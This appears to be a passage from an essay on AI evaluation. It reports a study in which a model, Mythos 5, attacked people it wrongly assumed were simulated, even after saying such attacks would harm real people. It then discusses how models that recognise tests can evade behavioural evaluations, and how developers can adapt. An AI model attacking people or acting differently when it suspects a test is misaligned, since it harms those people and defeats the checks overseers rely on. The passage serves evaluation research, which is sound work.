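Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

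A model that recognises tests is far from a diagonal policy, because it reacts to signs of a test, such as an artificial-looking task, rather than to each technique on a list. At most, it defeats methods that judge it by its behaviour in tests it can recognise. An output check and a certifier that reads a policy's code both work the same way whether or not the model suspects a test.

Developers can also adapt their tests once they have seen what the model reacts to, for example by building them from records of real tasks. The model may find other signs of a test, but it can misread them. If it mistakes a test for real use, it may reveal how it behaves when nobody is checking.
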